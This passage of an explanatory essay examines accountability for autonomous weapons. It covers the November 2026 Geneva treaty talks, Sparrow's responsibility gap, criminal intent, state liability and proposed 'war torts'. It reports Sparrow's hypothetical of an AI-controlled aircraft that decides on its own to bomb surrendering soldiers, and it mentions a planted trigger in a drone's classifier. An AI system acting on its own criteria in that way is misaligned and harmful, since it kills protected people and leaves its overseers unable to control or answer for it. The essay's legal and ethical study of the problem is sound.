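| The road drone | Only if the road is certain to stay free of civilians |

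The ban on unpredictable weapons would be the hardest to apply. Any learned classifier is somewhat unpredictable, so states would argue about what counts as sufficiently predictable. The ban on targeting people is clearer, though inspectors would struggle to check compliance from the outside.

The ICRC argues that such a treaty could work by pointing to weapons that states banned before armies used them, such as blinding lasers. It acknowledges that full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded these weapons. Since armies already use autonomous weapons, landmines are a closer comparison. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. In 1997, most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The number of mine victims fell greatly, but some military powers refused to give up anti-personnel mines before their rivals did.

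### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In August 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for binding rules and warned that the risks "have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. They hoped that a Geneva conference of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would start negotiations. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

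Most states wanted a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee, proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls. Jurist reported that, during the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to a treaty is a weaker commitment than supporting one, but the objectors were clearly a minority.

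Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, 16 November. It argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and it cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks about them. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that two European Union diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

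Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the week.

| When | What states would do under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
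| About 2 am on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3.30 am | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and part of this account comes from what delegates said in the corridors. But the Associated Press also reported, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord without committing themselves to binding rules.

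The parties adopted this mandate early on 21 November. The group of government experts is to draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The decision doesn't restrict any weapon in the meantime, and Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

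Løvold thinks supporters should now pursue a treaty elsewhere. States did this with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and many joined each treaty, but Russia and the United States joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make these weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the states developing them fastest.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Whatever rules a state accepts, an autonomous weapon may still kill someone it shouldn't. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would then deserve the blame. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI. It correctly identifies soldiers who have laid down their weapons and deliberately bombs them, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

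The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the machine learns from experience, its choices may no longer be attributable to the programmers. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

Responsibility could instead fall on the commander. We hold an artillery officer responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk by firing. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to a robot that is merely unreliable. But the more a machine chooses targets by its own criteria, the less the commander controls what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander.

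The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. We could switch it off or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that moves us as human suffering does. Sending such a machine to war would be as serious as sending a soldier, and armies would lose one of their main reasons for building it.

Sparrow compares such machines with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to take full responsibility. He argues that a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". He therefore concludes that using the machines would be unethical.

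The argument is much weaker for today's drones. Sparrow partly accepts this, writing that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A classifier that scores trucks has no reasons for attacking, so it doesn't add a new agent between the commander and the death. Human approval may not remove the problem, since a pilot who fires at an icon on a screen depends on the software that identified the aircraft.

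But responsibility can also disappear in a more ordinary way. Suppose the road drone kills a family in the evacuation column. The contractor had disclosed that the drone was untested on columns of farm vehicles. The reviewers had approved it for roads under curfew, and the commander launched it during a curfew. The operator picked "truck, military" from the menu. The official who lifted the curfew had never heard of the drone. All of them have a reasonable defence, because each knew at most part of what the drone would do.

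American law gives the contractor further protection. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, people injured by faulty military equipment generally can't sue its maker if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. The disclosure condition resembles Sparrow's point about programmers who give a warning. The rule encourages companies to report known faults but gives them less reason to look for unknown ones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the experts' report for the Geneva conference assigned no responsibility to technology companies, and wants those companies to be liable.

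### Why intent depends on the objective

The International Criminal Court can generally convict someone only if that person acted with intent and knowledge. For a result such as a death, the person must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so knowing that there was a risk isn't enough.

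If investigators recover a drone that killed a family, its programmed objective can be the main evidence of what its owners meant to do.

| What they find | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| A profile for "any vehicle", and a message telling the commander about the evacuation | The commander knew that the drone would attack civilians |
| A profile for "military truck", and training pictures that show army trucks only in columns | Nobody intended it, though the contractor may have been careless |
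| A planted trigger that matches a mark on the family's car | The person who planted it may have intended the deaths, and the commander did not |
| No readable memory | Any of these is possible |

If the weapon has no readable memory, a prosecutor may be unable to prove a crime even if there was one. The law also gives a commander some reason not to ask what the weapon attacks, because someone who doesn't know its objective is less likely to know that it will kill civilians.

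Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Probably nobody did, but intentionally attacking civilian objects is itself a war crime, so a prosecutor could instead ask whether the Russian team knew that the fuel tanks were civilian. The target classes that Ukrainian officials say they found in the drones' code would help answer that question. The case therefore shows how a known objective can support a prosecution more than it shows how a death can leave nobody accountable.

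Large numbers of drones raise a harder question. During the curfew, 0.6 per cent of the road drone's attacks hit a civilian vehicle. If a commander sends 300 such drones and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0058)^{300} \approx 0.83$$

For 1,000 drones, the chance that civilians will be hit is 99.7 per cent. The commander can then be virtually certain that civilians will be hit, without expecting any particular attack to hit them. No court seems to have settled whether such certainty counts as knowledge. Most artillery commanders could make a similar calculation, and nobody treats them all as murderers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. If so, certainty about the attacks as a whole would not be enough.

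### Blaming the decision to launch

One reply to Sparrow is that the commander is at fault for using a weapon whose behaviour nobody understood, and that not knowing what it would do is no excuse. This fits the ICRC's view that users must judge every possible strike before they launch the weapon.

This is convincing for a commander who ignored reasons to doubt the weapon, but less so for one who read the review, asked sensible questions and got wrong answers. It also needs a court that accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, and national courts can often do the same, but the International Criminal Court generally can't. That court can hold commanders responsible for crimes they should have known about, but only crimes by people under them, and a drone can't commit a crime.

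A commander's excuse of ignorance gets weaker with each mistake the commander learns about. Once a commander knows that a drone has attacked a column of farm vehicles, sending another over a similar column is far more blameworthy. But if the drones fly over enemy territory without a communications link, the commander may honestly not know about such attacks for months.

### Making the state answer

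A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove what a particular officer intended. This avoids much of Sparrow's problem, because the state chose to buy the weapon, set the rules for its use and sent it to war.

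However, a civilian death does not always violate the law. If the army took all feasible precautions and made an honest mistake, it may have complied. To show otherwise, the victim's family would have to know what the drone was supposed to attack and how the army had tested it, and the state holds those records. The family also needs a court that can hear the claim, and international courts usually have power over a state only if it has consented.

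Ukraine's case is unusual because Russia's invasion is itself unlawful. The Council of Europe's Register of Damage, founded in 2023, records claims for harm caused by Russia's unlawful acts in or against Ukraine, including the death of close relatives. The families in Zaporizhzhia should therefore not need to prove what the drone was programmed to target. However, the register doesn't pay claims, and Russia has not agreed to pay them.

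### Liability without fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that international law should develop "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the person responsible must compensate the victim. Under her proposal, states would pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even if nobody intended them. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

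States have accepted something similar for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. In 1996, without admitting fault, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Iran Air Flight 655, which the US military had shot down by mistake.

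If states had to pay for lawful harm too, a family would need to show only that a drone killed their relative and whose drone it was. They would not need to know its target profile or prove that its classifier had failed. This would help greatly when the drone has destroyed itself, although the owner of a cheap drone built from commercial parts can also be hard to identify.

Payments could also affect how armies use the weapons. Suppose a state owes $200,000 for each civilian death and a wrongful attack by the road drone kills two people on average. Under curfew, the chance of a wrongful attack is 0.6 per cent, so the expected bill is $2,400 per attack. During an evacuation, the chance is 50 per cent and the expected bill rises to $200,000. This difference gives the army a good reason to telephone the district before each flight.

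A rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. Money also doesn't satisfy Sparrow, who thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. A fund could pay the family without anyone examining the drone's records. To prevent this, a scheme could require the state to disclose the target profile and settings along with the payment, but that would make states even less willing to join. The Geneva mandate allows the experts to discuss compensation, but any proposal would need the consent of the governments that would have to pay.
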